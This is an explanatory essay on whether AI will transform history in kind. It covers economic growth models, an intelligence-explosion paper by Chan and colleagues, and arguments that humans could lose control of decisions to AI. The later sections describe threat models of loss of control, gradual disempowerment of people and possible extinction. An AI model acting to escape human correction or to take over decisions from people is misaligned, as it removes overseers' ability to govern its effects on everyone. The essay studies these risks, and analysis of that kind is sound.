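# Will AI change human history in kind? Claims of transformation and predictions of catastrophe

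## What counts as a change in kind

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing techniques that let machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, holding a conversation or writing software. Some writers hold that AI will change how human societies work as deeply as farming did from about ten thousand years ago, or as mechanised industry did from the eighteenth century. This claim, called the transformation thesis, leaves open whether the change will be good or bad. Other writers expect AI to matter a great deal but see it as a further stage of what the Industrial Revolution began. The two camps disagree about whether AI will bring a change in kind, meaning one after which the old patterns of growth, work or government no longer hold.

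People say "AI will transform the world" about changes of very different sizes, so the sentence alone doesn't show which of these views a speaker holds. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) collects some examples. The White House suggested in 2018 that AI was already "quickly transforming American life and American business". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said at Davos in 2020 that AI was more profound than fire or electricity. Academic definitions were not much more precise. One covered any advanced AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but left "radical" undefined. Another covered AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very wide range.

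Loose usage persists. *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?* (López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente, 2024) includes fire, the wheel, writing and the steam engine in its list of technological turning points for civilisation, but also penicillin, genetic engineering and space exploration. AI could belong on that list and still leave the basic workings of economies and governments largely unchanged.

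Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used "transformative AI" to mean AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most newcomers took the phrase to mean much less. He suspected that it reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for a far smaller change. To show the size he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution is much larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and much larger than the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions.

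### General-purpose technologies

General-purpose technologies cause much of what people call transformation. They improve for a long time, spread to most sectors and lead to many further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau, two economists who compare the eras of electricity and information technology, take these criteria from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet as examples. It also explains that such technologies can sustain growth because improvements in the core technology and inventions in the sectors that use it make each other more valuable. For example, better electric motors make it worth redesigning factories, which creates demand for better motors.

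Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that productivity tends to rise noticeably only after a technology has made some of its early improvements and other people have invented the many things that go with it. Flat productivity figures in the early years are therefore weak evidence that a technology will stay unimportant, but they are no evidence that it is about to take off, since an unimportant technology would produce the same figures.

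Economists also quarrel over rank within the class. Robert Gordon has argued that information technology does not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that the two eras are similar. Even if Gordon is wrong, the computer has only equalled electricity, and electricity belongs to a fairly long series. The economist Robert Ayres counted five clusters of new technology since 1770:

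- coal in place of water power
- steam in textiles and on the railways
- steel, electric light, telephones and motors
- synthetic materials and electronics
- the merging of computers with telecommunications

By this count, a new cluster of technologies has appeared every few decades for two centuries. If AI is the sixth, it will bring large changes, but the series will continue. The transformation thesis is about a bigger change than that, so showing that AI is a general-purpose technology is not enough to establish it.

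### Why historians set two revolutions apart

For most of the past, inventions did not lead to lasting growth. Mokyr (2017), an economic historian at Northwestern University, estimates that a stationary state describes the world economy's long-run behaviour well for about 97 percent of recorded history. An invention might transform the trade that used it, but progress would then slow or stop.

On this view, the inventions of the late eighteenth century are remarkable mainly for what came after them. A second wave followed after 1820, with an automatic spinning machine in 1825, the hot-blast furnace for iron in 1829 and the telegraph in the late 1830s. Mokyr (2005) thinks this continued invention separated the episode from all earlier ones. He imagines a West that instead switched once from wool to cotton and once from muscle to steam, then settled down with its new spinning machines, wrought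 iron and stationary steam engines, much as Europe had settled down after a wave of inventions in the fifteenth century.

His explanation is that knowing how to make something work and knowing why it works each advance the other. Craftsmen who know only how must rely on trial and error, and they soon run short of things to try. Knowing why a method works lets them refine it, apply it to other trades and avoid dead ends. Engineers, for example, built working steam engines well before anyone understood them properly. In the decades after 1824, scientists came to see the steam engine as a device that runs on heat, whereas earlier engineers had thought it ran on pressure. That understanding led to better engines. It also showed that a steam engine would always waste most of its fuel, however much anyone improved it, and so pointed towards internal combustion.

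In physics, a phase transition is the point at which a substance begins to behave by different rules, as water does when it freezes. Mokyr, quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, called the Industrial Revolution a "phase transition in economic history, in which the old parameters no longer hold". The comparison is useful because it separates a change in kind from a merely large change, such as when water warms from 20 to 60 degrees but stays liquid.

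Not every historian accepts this picture. Mokyr reports that in the 1990s many wrote of the "so-called" Industrial Revolution and stressed how slowly the British economy had changed after 1760 and how much it kept from earlier times. He grants that income growth in Britain was modest in the classic decades, but argues that the mechanised part of the economy was still small and that war, bad harvests and fast population growth hid its effects. Growth in income per head sped up only after 1830, to around 1.1 percent a year. I find this explanation persuasive as history, but it suggests that such a change is hard to spot early, since a careful observer in 1800 with good statistics could reasonably have missed it.

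Muehlhauser leaves farming off his charts because most of the shift to farming happened before recorded history. The case for farming rests instead on the way of life it ended, as people who had lived as hunter-gatherers came to live in large, settled civilisations. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life enormously, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that neither altered the nature of civilisation as farming did, or changed the course of long-run measures of well-being as the Industrial Revolution did.

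### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turn this history into a scale. In their account, every transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it could have. They say "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change can become hard to undo because people depend on it. Removing electricity now, for example, would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that many people would die. A change can also last because it alters incentives, as nuclear weapons did for the great powers.

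Irreversibility alone does not make a change important. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is widely considered a poor layout, but typists are stuck with it. So the scale also needs to include breadth, which is the number of different parts of life a change reaches, and extremity, which is the size of the change relative to its period.

| Level | What the change must be | Historical case | AI that might cause it |
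|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important parts of life | Electricity | Much better language models, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | All of the above, and extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems able to do most economically relevant tasks |

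Nuclear weapons are narrowly transformative. Governments cannot unlearn how to build them, so the change is practically irreversible, but its effects fall mostly on war and international relations. Electricity ranks a level higher because it is just as hard to give up and affects almost everything people do. It ranks no higher than that because it did not come with a sharp bend in the long-run measures, world output and war-making capacity. The Industrial Revolution did come with such a bend. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot both measures over roughly four thousand years, and both lines turn steeply upwards in the industrial period, even on a logarithmic scale, which flattens steep growth.

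The scale has no level for a change that is both extreme and narrow, such as the effect of nuclear weapons on war. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that extremity and breadth don't always go together, but they set such cases aside for practical reasons. With AI, this may leave out important changes, since an AI weapon or a surveillance system could matter enormously without affecting most of economic life. The levels also describe potential, so a technology can count as transformative even if it never transforms anything because governments ban it or firms find no use for it.

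Most usefully for the AI debate, they find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever brought about a change of the highest level by itself. Steam is the obvious candidate, but historians disagree about how much it mattered. Mokyr argues that without Britain, industrialisation would have come some decades later and might have relied more on French water power and Dutch wind power, with fairly similar results. If he is right, steam was replaceable, and the change came from a cluster of technologies and the society that kept producing them.

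This might seem a reason to doubt that AI alone could bring about a change in kind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. This only partly answers the doubt, because electricity also yielded a cluster (light, motors, telephones), and they place electricity on the middle level.

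### From the ultraintelligent machine to transformative AI

The idea that AI could change history in kind is much older than the present technology. Its classic form comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

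Good's argument has the same shape as Mokyr's loop, with each advance making the next one easier, and it raises the same question of whether the loop continues or fades as most waves of invention have. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but his definition doesn't give enough support for the step from "can design a better machine" to "can do so again and again, quickly", because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Although Good was sounding an alarm, the abstract of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

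Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in a 1993 essay on what he called the Singularity. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he described the essence of the event as the arrival of minds greater than human ones. Without them, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". An economy could therefore become far wealthier without undergoing the change Vinge described.

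Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, moved the emphasis from minds to consequences. Writing for Open Philanthropy, he defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the one that farming or industry brought. Since that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

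- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

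Karnofsky warned that neither definition strictly implies the other. The condition about jobs, for example, concerns what AI systems can do, while the shorter definition concerns what happens to the world. If firms, regulators and customers adopted capable systems slowly, AI could meet the jobs condition years before it met the shorter definition, and much of the dispute over AI and history is about how long the delay would last. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, though he described such developments as nearly impossible to forecast.

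LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that "transformative AI" is defined by its effects, while the related terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" are defined by abilities. AGI is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Karnofsky expected that either would probably be transformative, but he wanted a term that did not require them. A system that sped up science as much as the Industrial Revolution sped up technology would count as transformative AI even if it could do little else.

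### Growth, decisions and irreversibility

These writers apply different tests of a change in kind, and AI could pass one and fail another.

Economists usually look for a lasting increase in the rate of growth, and a higher level of output is not enough. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year and AI adds an extra 20 percent to its output over ten years. Growth would run at just under 4 percent for the decade and then drop back to 2. People would be a good deal richer, but the economy would work as it had before, like Mokyr's imaginary West after its single switch from wool to cotton.

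Good's proviso about docility and Vinge's greater-than-human minds suggest another test, based on who makes the decisions. Farming and the Industrial Revolution moved power from some people to others, but people held it throughout. A society in which machines decided what to research, whom to hire or when to fight would differ from every earlier one, whatever its growth rate. The most relevant systems here are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with limited human direction. Neither Karnofsky's definitions nor the three levels directly cover who decides. Machines have never taken over such decisions before, so a forecaster who expects them to has less historical evidence than one who expects faster growth.

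The remaining test is whether the change is practically irreversible. Nuclear weapons pass this test, though they haven't raised the growth rate or taken decisions away from humans. A handover of decisions to machines might be reversible if people kept the skills and legal power to take those decisions back. Whether a change can be reversed also depends on the means people have at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radically transformative AI might undo conditions that once looked permanent, such as the inequalities that colonialism left between nations.

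An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, is irreversible by definition. The spread of electricity is also irreversible for practical purposes, but it was not a catastrophe, so a forecast that AI will permanently change the world is not by itself a forecast of catastrophe.

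## The claim that AI will start a new era of economic growth

Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) assesses how likely it is that growth will pass 30 percent a year by 2100, a pace known as explosive growth. Davidson writes in a short introduction to the report that the economy would then double every two or three years. By the time a newborn turns eighteen, an economy growing 3 percent a year is about 1.7 times its original size, while one growing 30 percent a year is more than a hundred times its original size.

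In the *"Most Important Century" Series* on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky makes the broader claim that the twenty-first century could be the most important ever for humanity, most likely because advanced AI leads to explosive growth and scientific advancement. Like Davidson, he proposes a mechanism, one that predates computers.

### People, ideas and output

For most of history, a society that found a hardier grain or a better plough grew more food, which kept more people alive. More people had more ideas, and some of those ideas raised output again.

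The loop could speed up because everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a plough. If a country doubles its people and tools and has enough land, it should produce about twice as much, since it could run two copies of the old economy. But twice as many people also come up with more inventions, and every farm and workshop can use each of them, so output more than doubles. Davidson's report explains the long acceleration of world output this way. Labour, capital and technology were all "accumulable", meaning that a rise in output increased the stock of each.

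The link between output and population then weakened. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a couple of hundred years ago people stopped having more children when they had more resources, and "got richer instead of more populous". After this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, extra output no longer led to more inventors. Davidson thinks this explains why income per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

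AI could repair the link, because a company that earns more money can buy more computer chips and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting twenty years for new researchers to grow up. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is more than threefold growth a year. Karnofsky argues that if AI systems could do everything that people do to advance science and technology, the old loop would run again, and much faster.

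In his series, he also disputes the idea that steady growth is the cautious forecast. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be around 10^70 times its present size, or more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. So growth at the modern rate cannot last even as long as farming has. This is a good reason not to treat the past two centuries of growth as normal, but it isn't evidence that growth will speed up, because growth could also fade.

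### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the level of technology, set to 1 today, and suppose it grows at a rate of g × A^e, where g is today's growth rate. The exponent e describes how the growth rate depends on the existing level of technology. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^e.

If e is zero, A grows at a constant rate, like money earning fixed compound interest. If e is negative, progress makes further progress harder, so growth slows. With e = −0.5 and a starting growth rate g of 2 percent, growth falls to 1 percent after a century. If e is positive, growth accelerates, and A becomes infinite at time 1/(e × g).

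With e = 0.5 and growth of 2 percent, that takes 100 years:

| Year | Growth rate per year | Level of technology (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |

A takes 50 years to quadruple the first time, then 25 years, then 12.5, and so on. There are infinitely many quadruplings, but together they take only 100 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the general version of this sum. Each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by the current speed, and A reaches infinity by a definite date if those times add up to a finite total.

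An economy that starts at 20 percent growth with the same exponent reaches that point in 10 years, because it follows the same curve as the economy in the table from year 90 onward. People who agree about the exponent can therefore differ by decades on the date if they disagree about the starting rate.

To work out what decides whether e is positive, Ord uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which contains two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers get in each other's way, so twice as many of them produce less than twice as much. Ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, growth would slow. Jones explains modern growth by the exponential rise in population, which kept supplying more researchers.

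Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips replace the people, and A measures how efficiently the software uses those chips. Doubling A then doubles the research work the chips can do. If this raises the flow of ideas by a factor of 1.6, after allowing for duplication, and the next ideas are 1.3 times harder to find, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23, and e is about 0.3. If the next ideas were 1.8 times harder to find, e would be negative and growth would slow down. The dispute over explosive growth is largely about how much additional research work raises the flow of ideas and how much harder new ideas become to find.

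In this version of the model, the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

No economy can produce an infinite amount, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes one will. If an equation predicts infinite output on some date, a factor it leaves out must change the course of growth by then. Physicists interpret infinities in their models the same way. Energy might run short, or technology might approach some limit, and growth would then slow, giving an S-shaped curve.

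The equation could still describe growth for a long time before that. In the table, technology improves a hundredfold and growth rises tenfold by year 90. Even if the model failed completely in year 91, the world would already have gone through a change larger than the Industrial Revolution, which would be enough to make the transformation thesis true.

Ord criticises the standard model, though, for allowing only steady growth, slower growth or growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. It does so because it assumes that growth depends on a power of A. Other equations give results in between. For example, if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, growth accelerates forever but A is finite on every date. Ord also points out that an AI system needs time to design, train and test its successor. If each generation takes at least three months, only four can fit into a year. A could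 still become enormous, but it cannot reach infinity unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero. He concludes that the most extreme kind of explosion is harder to get than recent economic models imply.

### A century of invention in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect very rapid technological development, such as a century's worth of progress in ten years, once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Their prediction doesn't require a positive exponent. They expect this pace even if AI systems never speed up their own improvement, even if companies soon stop adding computing power, and even if gains in the efficiency of AI software slow down.

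MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that even if AI improved only half as fast as it does now, it could come to add more to technological progress than all human researchers combined. Its research capacity could then grow another millionfold within a decade, or about fourfold every year. If duplication wasted so much of this effort that the pace of discovery rose only with the square root of research capacity, discovery would still become a thousand times faster. Even if ideas also became a hundred times harder to find, discovery would be ten times faster than before.

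If output kept up with invention, economic growth would also meet Davidson's definition. A century of growth at 3 percent a year makes an economy about 19 times larger, and growing that much in ten years requires a rate of about 34 percent a year. Output might well lag behind invention, since people have to build factories and learn to use the new machines.

The thesis that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade seems the easiest in this debate to defend, because most objections to the feedback loop don't refute it. However, it depends mainly on AI being able to substitute for human researchers. An AI system that can write a brilliant research plan but cannot grow a crop, run a clinical trial or build a reactor substitutes for only part of what researchers do.

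### The tasks that stay slow

A plant-breeding project might take ten months, with nine spent on reading, planning and analysis and one spent waiting for seedlings. If AI makes the desk work instant but the seedlings grow no faster, the project takes one month. In general, if 90 percent of research work becomes instant and the rest does not speed up, research is at most ten times faster, no matter how intelligent the AI is or how many copies of it are running.

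With this ceiling, the model no longer reaches infinity. If growth rises in step with the speed of research, the growth rate of the economy in the table would rise until it reached 20 percent a year in year 90, and would then stop rising.

Advocates can accept this arithmetic and still keep much of their claim, because research at ten times its present speed would produce a century of progress in a decade. They can also question whether the slow part will stay the same size. If AI and robots later take over nine-tenths of the remaining work, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Researchers can also rearrange their work around whatever is scarce, for instance by using simulations to choose which experiment is worth a month's wait. Davidson and several co-authors have since modelled an economy in which automation advances in both software and hardware, and found that sufficiently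 fast automation could in principle set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay slow, but some are slow for reasons that intelligence doesn't obviously remove. For example, a doctor who wants to know how patients fare five years after taking a drug has to wait five years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the outcome.

Economists disagree about how much weight to give these tasks, and some have argued both sides. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that fully automating research could produce an infinity like the one in the model above, but also that growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve, even when machines do everything else very well. Benjamin Jones later reviewed Davidson's report and found it thought-provoking and balanced on rival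 growth models and readings of history.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the average saving on each, and estimated that productivity would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. His calculation excludes any revolution in how scientists make discoveries, which he thought unlikely within the decade. The case for explosive growth depends entirely on such a revolution, so his estimate in effect assumes that the loop will not start soon. It also relies on judgements, made before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, about which tasks AI could do.

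Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also has a post at Anthropic, takes the possibility of an explosion much more seriously. He co-wrote the most prominent recent statement of it.

### The warning of September 2026

More than twenty researchers published that statement on 28 September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the techniques behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Several work for companies that would profit from the technology, which is a reason for some caution, although they also see evidence that outsiders don't.

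Their subject is an intelligence explosion, which is narrower than the growth of the world economy. They define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

The paper reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and that, by some tentative extrapolations, they will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Once such systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. If AI research were fully automated, efficiency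 gains at even their present pace would enlarge this AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Such a workforce would keep speeding up only if the added research labour outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which corresponds to a positive e in the simple model, and fades if r is below 1. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

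The paper acknowledges many possible obstacles. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and if these experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the experiments do need that much more. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and it is unclear how far better methods could shorten them. Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI systems can learn mathematics and programming by checking their own attempts, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and noisy results from the physical world.

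According to the paper, the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. The paper concludes that a coherent route to an explosion exists and fits the evidence so far, but it does not predict that one will happen.

A day before the paper appeared, the technology writer Ramez Naam published a more sceptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he allows that he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI. His figure is hard to reconcile with values of r well above 1. Because these two careful readings of the evidence disagree about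 whether the loop can sustain itself, neither deserves much confidence. Naam, like Chan and colleagues, asks for better data.

Specialists' opinions also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff may know more about what the newest systems can do, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism, and interviews can't show which.

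Even a complete intelligence explosion might leave the wider economy growing slowly for some time. Chan and colleagues concede that AI systems far better than people at everything may not speed up technology by much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. Someone could therefore accept their argument about AI and still doubt Davidson's 30 percent.

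### What explosive growth would leave undecided

The growth model includes technology and researchers but not owners, wages or governments, so it does not predict who would benefit from growth of 30 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that everyone could have a way of life that today's billionaires would envy. The same growth rate is also possible in a society where AI systems do most of the work, their owners collect most of the income and other people's wages fall.

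Fast growth also does not determine who governs. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A government or company that pulled far ahead in AI might escape them. Automating the work of the state could also mean that a would-be ruler needs the cooperation of fewer people. The research organisation GovAI's summary of the paper lists possible responses, including a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and international agreements to pace progress. If governments adopted such measures, growth might be slower than the models suggest.

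Karnofsky thinks it very unclear whether the future he describes would be good or bad. He sees a good chance that humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events. Chan and colleagues include human extinction among the most extreme results of losing control of AI systems. The growth equation doesn't help in judging that danger, because once machines do the research and the rest of the work, output could follow the same curve whether people were benefiting from it or extinct.

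## The claim that people will stop making the decisions that shape history

Some writers think AI could change human history in kind even if the world economy keeps growing at its usual pace. They think this change would come when machines, instead of people, decided whom to tax, what to build and when to go to war.

### Machines that decide and tell stories

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done much to popularise this view, notably in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. He argues that earlier technologies stored or spread people's existing ideas, while AI can produce ideas and make decisions itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short post about *Nexus*, he writes that Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book, as AI can. He told Edwards (2024), in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, that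 AI, unlike an atom bomb, can decide whom to bomb.

Writing matters so much to Harari because he thinks human power comes from shared stories. Chimpanzees cooperate only in small groups, he told Edwards, but millions of human strangers can work together because they believe the same stories. His favourite example is money. A banknote is a worthless piece of paper, but a baker will exchange bread for it because he expects everyone else to accept it too. Until now, people have written all of these stories. If religions and financial systems depend on them in this way, whoever writes them can influence what millions of people do together.

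Harari made the same case in *The Economist* in April 2023, where he claimed that AI had hacked language, which he called the operating system of human civilisation. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces some of his examples, such as AI tools that mass-produce political content before an election. He also imagined cults whose sacred texts no human wrote. He concluded that the human-dominated part of history might end while history itself continued. He repeated the warning that September, as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*.

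His example from finance shows more clearly how people could lose control of a decision. He expects AI to invent financial devices that nobody can understand, let alone regulate. Suppose AI systems at several banks design new contracts and trade them with one another, and a regulator has to judge whether the contracts put savers at risk. If no human expert can understand them, the regulator can ban them all or use another AI system to assess them. The regulator would still sign the ruling, but would have little basis for rejecting the AI's assessment.

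Robinson objects in the review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* that AI only simulates thought. That may be true, but Harari's argument doesn't require AI to think. A bank that refuses a mortgage because of a program's score has handed over the decision, whether or not the program understands what a mortgage is. A better objection is that somebody chose to use the program. A general who lets a drone pick its own targets has also made a decision, and he can still ground the drone. Harari shows that machines can make decisions, but he also needs to explain why people could not take back the power to make them.

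### Conclusions that nobody can explain

People might stop making the decisions that shape history because they no longer understand AI's decisions well enough to overrule them. Former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher explored this possibility in *The Age of AI* (2021). Their examples include AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and won with sacrifices that strong human players would have rejected. In another example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to find halicin, an antibiotic that kills some drug-resistant bacteria. The AI had picked up links between the structure of molecules and their effect on bacteria that people had not noticed and perhaps could not describe.

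In both cases, people could check the answer without understanding how the machine reached it. AlphaZero won its games, and halicin killed bacteria in the laboratory. Doctors have often worked this way. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But a president whose AI adviser recommends moving a fleet during a crisis cannot run the crisis twice to see which choice was better. If the adviser has been right many times before, the president may well follow the recommendation without knowing the reasons for it.

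*Genesis*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out in 2024, about a year after Kissinger's death. It warns that people could go back to accepting authority without explanation, as most did before the modern era. The danger is greatest where people can neither follow the reasoning nor test the result, as in much of war and diplomacy. Some writers regard AI as one more system that people can live with but nobody fully understands, like markets and bureaucracies, but those have always needed people to run them and AI may not.

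### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole argument on institutions' need for people. States, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. According to the paper, people may have even more influence, though less visibly, because these institutions cannot function without human work and thought.

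Firms need workers, so they pay wages, which workers spend on things they want. Labour has received about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Therefore, although nobody designed it to, the economy mostly makes what people want to buy.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and they invested in schooling and the rule of law. Kulveit and colleagues consider this investment a substantial reason why both countries later became democracies.

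Cultures depend on human attention. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to run out of followers, which limits the damage it can do.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others, so institutions still needed people. AI might be able to do the new tasks as well. Institutions could then manage without people, and competition would push them to do so. A company that has a person approve every purchase will lose business to a rival that doesn't. Companies can copy AI systems much faster than they can train people, and they don't have to pay payroll taxes or provide safe working conditions for software. Once students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which will give employers even more reason to automate. Governments face similar pressure from military rivals.

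None of this requires an AI system that wants power or a person who plans the outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists this one as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. There may therefore be no obvious moment to object, and there may be no warning from wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so a decade of good pay would not prove the argument wrong.

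### A state that stops depending on wages

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to need people less, partly because they will lose tax revenue from workers. Suppose a country's economy grows by 2 percent a year, an ordinary rate, for thirty years. Meanwhile, AI-run firms replace most workers, and wages fall from 60 to 10 percent of national income. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent throughout.

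| | At the start | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Wages | 600 | 180 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,620 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 54 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 324 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 378 |
| Share of revenue lost if wages fall by a tenth | 7% | 1.4% |
| Share of revenue lost if profits fall by a tenth | 3% | 9% |

At the start, a government that neglects its schools or provokes a long strike soon hurts its own budget. Thirty years later, doing either costs it very little, while anything that slows the AI-run firms costs it a lot. If electricity runs short, the finance ministry has a strong reason to supply data centres before homes.

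The government has 45 percent more money than before, and it might use some of this to pay everyone a monthly income. People could live comfortably on that, but they would have less bargaining power. They would no longer pay most of the taxes, so threatening to stop working would put less pressure on the government, which could also threaten to stop their payments.

People still vote in this country, so the example shows only that the government has less reason to please them between elections. The AI-run firms also have owners, and if those owners end up in charge, power has only passed from many people to a few. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that such a concentration of economic power could undermine democracy. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes an unlikely but extreme version in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic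 institutions. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, where the people who gained power were also human.

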